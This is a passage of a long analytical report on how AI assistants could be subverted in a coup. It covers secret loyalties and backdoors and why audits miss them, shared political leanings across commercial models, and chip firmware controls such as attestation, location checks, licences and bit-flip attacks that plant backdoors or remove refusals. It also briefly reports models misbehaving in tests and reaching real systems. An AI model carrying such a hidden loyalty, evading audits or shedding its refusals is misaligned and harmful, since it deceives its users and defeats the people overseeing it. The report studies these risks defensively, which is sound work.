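An auditor could try every combination of name and condition, which would take 100,000 conversations with 25 names, 200 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive, but AuditBench involved more than 11,000 investigations, and a government could probably afford nine times as many for a model its country depended on. The open-ended list of possible conditions is a harder problem. If a loyalty activates only during a coup, the auditors would have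 to simulate a coup convincingly enough that a model already prone to detecting tests would respond as if it were real.

Banerjee also suggests that defenders could plant a similar loyalty in a model of their own, learn what traces it leaves, and look for those traces in other models. He doesn't claim that this is likely to work. Encouragingly, MacDiarmid and colleagues detected models like those in *Sleeper Agents* with linear probes, simple formulas that turn a model's internal activity into a score. But Lamerton and Roger note that nobody yet knows whether probes would work on models trained specifically to deceive. In AuditBench, tools that exposed behaviours planted with documents were often useless against the same behaviours planted with demonstrations, so defenders would have to try several planting methods and hope that the attacker had used one of them.

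Banerjee also argues that attackers will often want to check whether the loyalty took hold, so there must be some way to detect it. This is true if the attacker checks by asking ordinary questions, but an attacker with a signature-based backdoor could check with a secret key that no defender has.

### Who can check what

The people with the most to lose from a secret loyalty usually have the least access to the model. The table compares what each party can do with a closed model and what someone who has downloaded a model's weights can do with them.

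| Check | Developer | Government, closed model | Customer, closed model | Holder of downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prefill answers or continue plain text | Yes | If the developer cooperates | If the service allows it | Yes |
| Examine internal activity | Yes | If the developer cooperates | No | Yes, with expert help |
| Read the training data | Yes | If the developer cooperates | Only if published | Only if published |

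Even a developer with full access can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems during tests. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained another incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Slanted answers are harder to find than break-ins, which leave plain evidence such as web addresses. And if the company's own leaders planted a hidden loyalty, they may also control the search for it.

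Outside evaluators often depend on what the developer gives them. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Government testers can sometimes go further, as when Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the test in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved and ran their own variations. A state can also make access a condition of buying a model, much as the Swiss authorities could examine the security of the cipher machines they bought.

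Few citizens will audit an assistant themselves, but this matters less for open-weight models. A million people with identical files need only one competent auditor, since a loyalty found in one copy is present in all of them. Customers of a hosted model can't rely on someone else's audit in this way, because the provider could give anyone who looks like an auditor an honest version and everyone else a version with a hidden loyalty, as Crypto AG sold secure machines to some governments and rigged ones to others.

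## Political leanings that commercial models share

A default disposition is the leaning a model shows when nobody has told it which way to lean, such as favouring one side in politics. Unlike a secret loyalty, it need not serve any particular actor, and it may be unintended, publicly known and easy for the user to change. Someone whose AI assistant slightly favours higher taxes has not lost control of it. But if most assistants in a country favour higher taxes and few people change the setting, the assistants will push voters across the country in the same direction.

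### Political questionnaires

Since 2023, researchers have reported that chatbots answer political questionnaires much as people on the left do. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found the same in six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. All six scored left of centre on the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. Each model was also closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63 per cent of 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, and on 75 to 82 per cent of the 293 that divided the parties most. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed 41 models on a single scale with 60,000 Americans who had taken an election survey, and every model was on the Democratic side.

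In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models fell in a narrow range to the left of parliament's centre, and their country of origin made no detectable difference. The main models from 19 families scored 92.3 out of 100 for agreement with one another, compared with 88.6 for politicians from the same party.

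The leaning did not carry over to practical decisions. Barmettler gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referenda and asked them to vote yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time. On the questionnaire, the other eight had agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but in the referenda they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more. Grok voted no 94 per cent of the time and Mistral 83 per cent, on both progressive and conservative proposals.

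Some of the results may have been in the models' training data, because the referenda had already taken place. GPT-5.4's choices matched the majority vote in 97.9 per cent of the referenda and in 92.3 per cent of the closest ones, rates high enough to suggest recall. Recalling results would make a model look more centrist than it is, since centrist parties are often on the winning side. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to assume that a left-wing score on a quiz predicts what a model will recommend about a particular law.

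### Free answers

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study of 24 models from eight companies by Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. The models answered 30 political questions in their own words, which is closer to how people use assistants than choosing between "agree" and "disagree". More than 10,000 Americans then rated the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left, although Republicans saw a stronger slant.

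The companies' models differed more in perceived slant than in their questionnaire results. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second, although the company advertises them as unbiased. The ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

*IssueBench* (2025) examined models as writing assistants and compared the positions in their texts with those of American voters. Averaged across issues, the models were about 0.3 from Democrats and about 0.8 from Republicans on the study's scale. But all of the models consistently opposed the death penalty, on which Democrats are almost evenly split.

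Developers run their own tests, which measure something different. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same kind of help for opposing political sides, such as essays defending Democratic and Republican health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. A model that writes equally good essays for both sides could do well on this test and still lean left when a user asks a neutral question.

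The comparison may also favor Claude, which ran with standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the requests, the results were broadly similar, but Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a large gap for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

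For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote questions on 100 topics, each in five versions ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A model graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, offering personal political opinions, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models, which reached 0.107 and 0.138. Angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones.

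OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers show any political bias. That estimate covers all answers, and most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, nearly a tenth of the political answers could be biased and OpenAI's estimate would still hold.

### Why the tests disagree

One reason is that models adjust their answers to who the user appears to be. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their most divisive questions with an added sentence in which the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. In a separate test, they asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear.

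| How the user introduced themselves | Answers closer to Democrats than Republicans (per cent, range across models) | Cases in which the model thought the user wanted the Democratic answer (per cent, average) |
|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77 | 75 |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93 | 87 |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43 | 19 |

When the researchers asked the models who was probably asking the questions, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. Some of the leaning that questionnaires detect may therefore be sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The leaning is still real, because someone who asks a question without introducing themselves gets the left-leaning answer. But a Republican who has mentioned their politics may get very different advice from what the audits describe.

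The form of the question also affects the results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma and Qwen models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most of the models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all affected their scores considerably. According to Barmettler, other researchers found that the choice of model explained over 90 per cent of the variation in scores and phrasing less than 2 per cent. The Gemma and Qwen study varied much more than phrasing, and its models came from only two developers, so they could be expected to differ less from one another. On the referenda Barmettler used, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages 98 per cent of the time, and Mistral only 50 per cent.

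Researchers also have to decide what counts as neutral. The centre of the Swiss parliament differs from the midpoint between American Democrats and Republicans. Researchers can avoid choosing a centre by asking the public to judge, but Hall acknowledges that people may see a factually wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted. He also notes that a model that never takes sides could reinforce the status quo.

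The exact size of the models' political leaning is uncertain, and so is its effect on their advice about particular decisions. Its direction in American politics is better established, since it appears in quizzes, surveys, open-ended answers and writing tasks, and both Democrats and Republicans notice it.

### Chinese and Western models

Using both Chinese and American models may add little political variety, because models from the two countries seem to lean the same way. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten models from each country two surveys about morality and values, and compared their responses with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. All 20 models answered more like the Americans. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model to answer as a Chinese person, made only a slight difference.

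*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), an earlier study, found clearer national differences. It had models describe prominent political figures in the six official UN languages, then analysed how favourable the descriptions were. Models from different regions judged the same people differently, and a single model's judgements could change with the language. According to the published version, it is hard to separate the effects of training data, language and local rules on content.

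These results are compatible, because a model can give broadly American answers about family and fairness and still describe China's leaders favorably. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Those regulations probably affect answers about the government more than answers about family life. The answers about governments and leaders matter more to people worried about a usurper.

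### The range of human preferences

The left-right scale is only one way to describe how models resemble each other. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The study produced Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 human comparisons of model answers.

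The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with a piece of writing. Each person saw 20 of them and picked a favourite from four possible answers to each. One answer expressed a value, another expressed the opposing value, and a third balanced the two. Most of the requests concerned one of two contrasts that social scientists use to compare cultures. The first is between traditional or religious values and secular ones, and the second is between security and self-expression. The models answered the same requests without being given options, and another model rated which values their answers expressed.

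People's answers varied widely in every country, with the average near the balanced answer. In English, all 21 models' answers were almost entirely secular and favoured self-expression, and their scores covered only 41 per cent of the people's scores. These leanings were weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional values in Hindi.

Some of the variety among people may be noise. Each person's position rests on about 14 choices split between the two contrasts, so someone who picked at random could end up far from the centre. But such noise would scatter people in every direction, and it doesn't explain why all the models fell on the same side.

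The models could express the missing values. When Zhang and colleagues collected four answers from the same model to one request, at least one answer was traditional only 15 per cent of the time on average. When they asked for four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 per cent. The models' answers are narrow by default, but a holder who knows to ask for other values is more likely to get them.

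### Causes of the similarity

One likely cause of these shared leanings is that developers train on much the same web pages. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that most of the political material they examined in English training data leaned left. But research cited by Barmettler found that base models start near the centre and move left when developers fine-tune them to follow instructions, so web text is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

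During fine-tuning, people or other models compare answers, usually under written guidelines, and training favours the answers they prefer. Similar guidelines at different companies could produce similar politics without anyone intending it. *IssueBench* suggests that models may support same-sex marriage because OpenAI and others train them to encourage fairness and kindness, rather than because Democrats support it. This is plausible, but testing it would require training the same model under different guidelines. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than open-weight ones. Differences in fine-tuning could explain that, but so could many other differences between the companies.

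Training models on one another's outputs could spread a leaning further. Zhang and colleagues point out that the answers people compare during fine-tuning usually come from existing models. If all four answers shown to a religious rater express secular values, the rater cannot register a different preference. The researchers found that several standard training methods could not teach a model the missing values from such data, even when the answers came from 21 models. *Phantom Transfer* showed that fondness for a country can pass between different developers' models through filtered data. How much such training contributes to the politics of commercial models is unknown, partly because developers seldom reveal whose outputs they trained on.

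The most detailed evidence concerns state-controlled media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages that matched articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of the material.

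To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on state-scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar events, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets of text had weaker effects. Llama 2's earlier training had included little Chinese, so the same number of articles would presumably have less effect on a model trained on much more Chinese text.

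Commercial models show a similar pattern. They could complete between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, and they described China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mainly within their borders, models asked in the national language were more favourable to governments that controlled the media more tightly. This result is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations.

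State media may have more influence in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. Some developers try to remove such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language data by topic, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses one side of certain debates.

### Whether a shared leaning matters

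A leaning could affect an election only if models change people's minds. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* cites a 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues in which supporters of Donald Trump leaned more towards Joe Biden after debating with a model. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. The conversations weakened the misconceptions. The effect was 28 per cent smaller when a short message first warned people that the model was biased against their party.

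Both experiments involved arguing with a model, and in the second the model was correcting a mistake, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of a slight slant in answers to people who only want information. Such a slant would probably persuade each person less, but it would reach far more people.

A political leaning that all AI assistants share would typically shift an election more than independent leanings of the same size, because independent leanings partly cancel out. In a hypothetical election, 10 million people vote, 3 million of them discuss it with AI assistants, and a shared leaning moves a net 2 per cent of those 3 million from one candidate to the other. The 60,000 switches change the margin by 120,000 votes, or 1.2 percentage points, enough to overturn a narrow win. If the 3 million were instead divided equally among five assistants, each with a leaning of the same size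 but equally likely to favour either candidate, the net number of switches would typically be about 60,000 ÷ √5, or 27,000, and the margin would change by about half a point.

A shared political leaning is a much weaker limit on diffused control than a backdoor. An assistant whose answers favour higher taxes will still organise a strike for a user who wants lower ones. The leaning may change what some citizens want, but it doesn't stop them from using their assistants to get it.

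Other defaults could do more harm during a coup. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of Barmettler's referendum questions in their shortest German version. Research he cites found that Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 per cent in English. If several developers trained their models to avoid contested politics, their assistants might all decline to say who was the lawful president when people most needed to know. A ruler who had controlled the press for years might also find that assistants already described him favourably in the national language, which a usurper could not arrange in a week.

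### Changing the default

Holders can tell a model to lean another way. A single sentence moved all six of the models Törnberg and Schimmel tested to the Republican side of their survey measure. In the study by Hall and his colleagues, people found models' answers less biased and of higher quality when the models were asked to be neutral. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own views, within its usage policy, and OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings for ChatGPT's tone and instructions.

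Instructing a model to change its political leaning doesn't always work. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, telling models to adopt an authoritarian left-wing persona failed to make most of them more authoritarian, and in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Chinese personas barely changed the models. People who think their assistant is neutral also have no reason to instruct it. Hall worries that if everyone did instruct their assistant, people would hear only what they already believed. That would be bad for public debate, but the assistants would at least stop pushing everyone in the same direction.

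Models from different countries differ in their leanings on national leaders, but the value surveys show Chinese models close to American ones. A country that imports its assistants from either China or the United States may also get few that share its public's outlook.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The American government has tried to address models' political leanings through its purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply it. New contracts for language models must require truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The guidance excludes national security systems but encourages agencies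 to apply it to them too. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions on the principles in May.

The neutrality principle forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A planted loyalty to a politician would clearly break this rule, but a leaning absorbed from web text might not, so the rule is a poor fit for most of the causes described above. The guidance also lets agencies ask for a model's standing instructions, bias test results, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Those disclosures could help expose a hidden slant.

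The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, has since written a milder contract clause. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to a draft, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It departs from the normal regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

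Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the contract clause no longer bans partisan or ideological judgements. Instead, vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want facts. But the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define, and may suspend a model at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

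Civil liberties groups welcomed the changes but still see a danger. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that the clause leaves an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor", though less than before. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation fears that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company. Hall argues in *AI’s Political Architecture* that the administration has not explained how to avoid sliding into censorship, but adds that without better tools, technology executives will make the decision.

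The reach of this power beyond government offices depends on how developers comply. A company could write separate standing instructions for federal customers' assistants and leave everyone else's unchanged. If it instead retrained its main model to satisfy Washington, the change would reach all its customers, including those abroad. If several companies did this, their models would become more alike even without shared weights or training data. An incumbent who wanted assistants to describe a disputed election his way might find it easier to pressure five vendors than to plant backdoors in five models. But the pressure would be harder to keep secret, because the vendors would know about it and users could see the answers change.

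## Control through chips and firmware

A ministry could run an American, a French and a Chinese model whose weights have nothing in common, but run all three on one rack of servers with chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Whoever controls the servers' firmware, the software built into a chip or board that runs before and beneath all other software, may be able to stop all three models at once.

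### One supplier beneath many models

At the start of 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips provided about 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest came from Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres. Under the formula used earlier for lineages, one supplier with 60 per cent keeps the effective number of suppliers below 2.8 (1 ÷ 0.6²), however many others there are.

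Each designer normally signs the firmware for its own chips, so Nvidia holds the signing keys for Nvidia chips. An AI server also contains a main processor, usually from Intel or AMD, with its own signed firmware. A third component, the baseboard management controller, is a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server or replace its firmware remotely, even when the main machine is off. Several competing server makers base this controller's firmware on one product, MegaRAC, from the American company AMI, so a customer who changes server brands may still have the same firmware supplier.

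### From power-on to a running model

Secure start-up begins with a short program that the manufacturer permanently stores in the chip. This program loads the next piece of firmware and checks its signature against a public key, whose fingerprint is also permanently stored in the chip. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way. Updates must pass the same test, and a counter that can only go up prevents anyone from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw.

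This protects holders from intruders who would install malicious firmware, but it also prevents holders from writing their own. Volunteers who maintained a free driver for Nvidia's graphics cards met this limit with the generation released in 2014. The cards started at a low speed, and only firmware signed by Nvidia could raise it, so people who used the free driver had slow cards for years.

Nvidia has also deliberately slowed one use of cards that people owned. In February 2021 it released a graphics card that roughly halved its own speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia soon accidentally removed the limit in a test version of its driver, and by May 2022 miners had software that bypassed the limit on most of the affected cards. The episode shows that a supplier can restrict one particular use of a chip, but that determined owners can get round the restriction.

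Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance what firmware a chip is running. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key that should never leave it. A verifier sends the chip a random number, so that no one can reuse an old answer. The chip returns a signed message containing that number and a hash of the firmware it started with. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against a list of approved versions.

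Nvidia has offered attestation since its H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022. An attestation report identifies the chip's firmware and settings, but not the AI model it runs unless other software adds a hash of the weights. The manufacturer issues the certificates and usually keeps the list of approved versions. If banks or government networks accepted only attested chips, the manufacturer could shut out a chip's holder by removing an entry from the list.

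Usage licences that expire would go further. In the usual proposal, a licence is a signed message that permits one particular chip to do a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, it stops or slows down unless it receives a new licence. Counting computation rather than time avoids the need for a trustworthy clock, and the holder can load the licence by hand on a machine with no internet connection. Intel already sells licences that switch on extra features in server processors after delivery, and Nvidia's software for sharing one chip among several virtual machines slows down without a licence. But no major maker is publicly known to sell an AI chip that stops working altogether when a licence lapses.

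Short licences would let the usurper stop the assistants faster. Suppose that the million assistants run on chips with 30-day licences whose expiry dates are spread evenly. If he stopped all renewals, only 23 per cent would have lapsed after a week. To stop 90 per cent in time, he would have to begin 27 days before the coup, and people would notice. With one-day licences, he could stop them all by the next day. The same speed makes short licences better for enforcing an agreement.

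### Working out where a chip is

A location check uses a chip's response time to work out how far away the chip could be. A server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal cannot have travelled more than 3,000 km in total, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark server.

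The real distance is usually much shorter. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which would reduce the radius to 1,000 km, and the chip also needs time to sign. But a verifier who assumed fibre speeds could underestimate the radius if the signal travelled by radio, which is faster.

Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a reply from Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore therefore rules out Hainan and mainland China. A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule them out, because southern China is within 1,500 km of Hanoi, close enough for a reply in that time. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested.

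Smugglers can't make a distant chip seem closer by relaying its messages through a nearby computer, because that only adds delay. But they could extract the chip's private key and put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer promptly while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The method is also fairly imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Light covers 20 miles and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so even tiny unexplained delays make the location estimate less precise.

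Two people told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* in Tom's Hardware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, says working prototypes of location checks exist on Nvidia's H100.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, as a way for customers to monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026, it said it would make the tool compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from signal delay and from data that the servers report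 about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

Knowing where a chip is doesn't let Nvidia switch it off. But within a year, Nvidia went from offering chip location as a service to requiring it of some customers, and anyone who holds its chips has to consider what it might require next.

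### Stopping a model and steering it

Someone who controls a chip's firmware can stop or slow a model without knowing anything about it, by preventing the chip from starting or by reducing its speed. Firmware that can read the chip's memory might also copy a user's messages, but spying is harder because the firmware would have to send them out over a network that the chip's holder may be watching or may have disconnected.

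Making the model serve someone else is harder still. The chip processes an assistant as a long series of multiplications, with nothing to mark which numbers represent a strike organiser's message. The attacker would have to change exactly the right numbers to get the behaviour he wanted without disrupting anything else. Ruining a model takes much less care. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto exploited a weakness in the memory of an Nvidia card to flip a single bit (a 0 or 1) of an image-recognition model, and its accuracy fell from 80 per cent to below 1 per cent.

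More precise changes have worked in laboratories. In 2020 Rakin and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image-recognition model by flipping 84 selected bits out of 88 million. The altered model then put 92 per cent of images containing a small pattern in the category they had chosen. Coalson and colleagues reported in 2024 that flipping fewer than 25 bits could make language models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Removing refusals is far simpler than instilling a loyalty that survives the unpredictable events of a coup, and nobody has publicly shown firmware instilling such a loyalty.

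These attacks required knowledge of the weights, which is easy to get for an open-weight model. Malicious firmware might recognise a popular model as it loaded and alter it in memory, leaving the file on disk unchanged, so an audit of the file would find nothing. Fine-tuning the model beforehand could spoil the alteration. A careful holder can also run the same model on two makes of chip and compare the results, a check that wouldn't work for a flaw in the weights themselves. The results should match apart from small rounding differences, although a comparison made before the trigger appears would miss the change.

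The table separates what people have built or demonstrated from what remains a proposal or a possibility.

| Control | Demonstrated or in use | Proposed or not publicly shown |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking unsigned firmware | Standard on current AI chips | |
| Slowing a chosen kind of work | Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining | Slowing a particular AI model or holder |
| Remote attestation | Reports of firmware and settings | Reliable reports of which model a chip is running or training |
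| Location checks | Prototypes and Nvidia's own tool | A legal requirement for exported AI chips |
| Expiring licences | Licences for software and extra features | Licences to run an AI chip at all |
| Steering a model | Flipped bits that plant a simple backdoor or remove refusals | A broad loyalty planted through firmware |

### Flaws in the foundations

A usurper may not need the supplier's cooperation if the firmware has a flaw. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed that attackers could bypass the login of AMI's MegaRAC firmware and take full control of affected servers. They could then install malicious software or damage a server so badly that it would not start. By June, the American cybersecurity agency had listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting. AMI issued a fix, but it spread slowly because each server maker had to adapt it and each owner had to install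 it. Repairs to derivative models are delayed in the same way.

Signature checks can fail too. Google researchers showed in 2025 that AMD had used an unsuitable mathematical function to verify updates to the lowest-level code in several generations of its processors. Someone with administrator access to a machine could therefore install code that AMD had never approved. The researchers demonstrated this by making the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time. Encryption depends on unpredictable numbers, so a subtler change could let an eavesdropper read protected messages while everything appeared to work, as happened with the rigged Crypto AG machines.

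Attestation is also vulnerable to people with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, American researchers described equipment costing under $1,000 that reads the signals between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD machines, and showed that this also undermined attestation for attached Nvidia chips. A government that relied on attestation to police a hostile country's data centres would therefore also need guards or tamper-proof enclosures.

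Some of these flaws give outsiders control, and others let owners escape control. Both groups would be tempted to attack a mechanism meant to stop every chip of one make.

### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American limits on sales to China. The United States blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow sales again. On 31 July, before sales had properly resumed, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in advanced chips, and American experts who had said that tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature.

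Some Americans had said something close to this. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters earlier that year that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed to track them. He planned a bill to have chips tracked and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors allowing remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that hackers could exploit a built-in kill switch. The regulator published no technical evidence for its suspicions. But Nvidia could not easily prove its denial either, since outsiders cannot inspect all of its firmware and a later signed update could change what a chip does.

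In August, Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop making parts for it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Colette Kress, the company's finance chief, said large orders had not appeared because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

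China had other reasons to turn buyers away from the H20. It wanted to help its own chip makers, and Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had offended Chinese officials by saying the aim was to get the country's developers "addicted" to American technology. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that the chip contained anything hidden, but better evidence that a large customer with an alternative can act on suspicion alone, which most of Crypto AG's customers failed to do.

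### American law in December 2026

Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill is meant to reveal when AI chips exported to one country end up in another, especially China. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them.

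The bill would let the department choose among facility inspections, company statements, and signals that a chip sends when it comes online, so it need not lead to on-chip tracking. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that "periodic" inspections could give smugglers time to move the evidence, and says inspectors should arrive at random or with little notice.

The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

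An earlier draft avoided remote shutdown. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the draft banned features that could disable a chip without due process, excluded consumer hardware, and postponed measures such as chip throttling until after a feasibility study. Foster wants to go further with a bill he intends to introduce in 2027, which would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

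The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026, but was not yet law. Lawmakers had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines. When lawmakers moved to add the three bills in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

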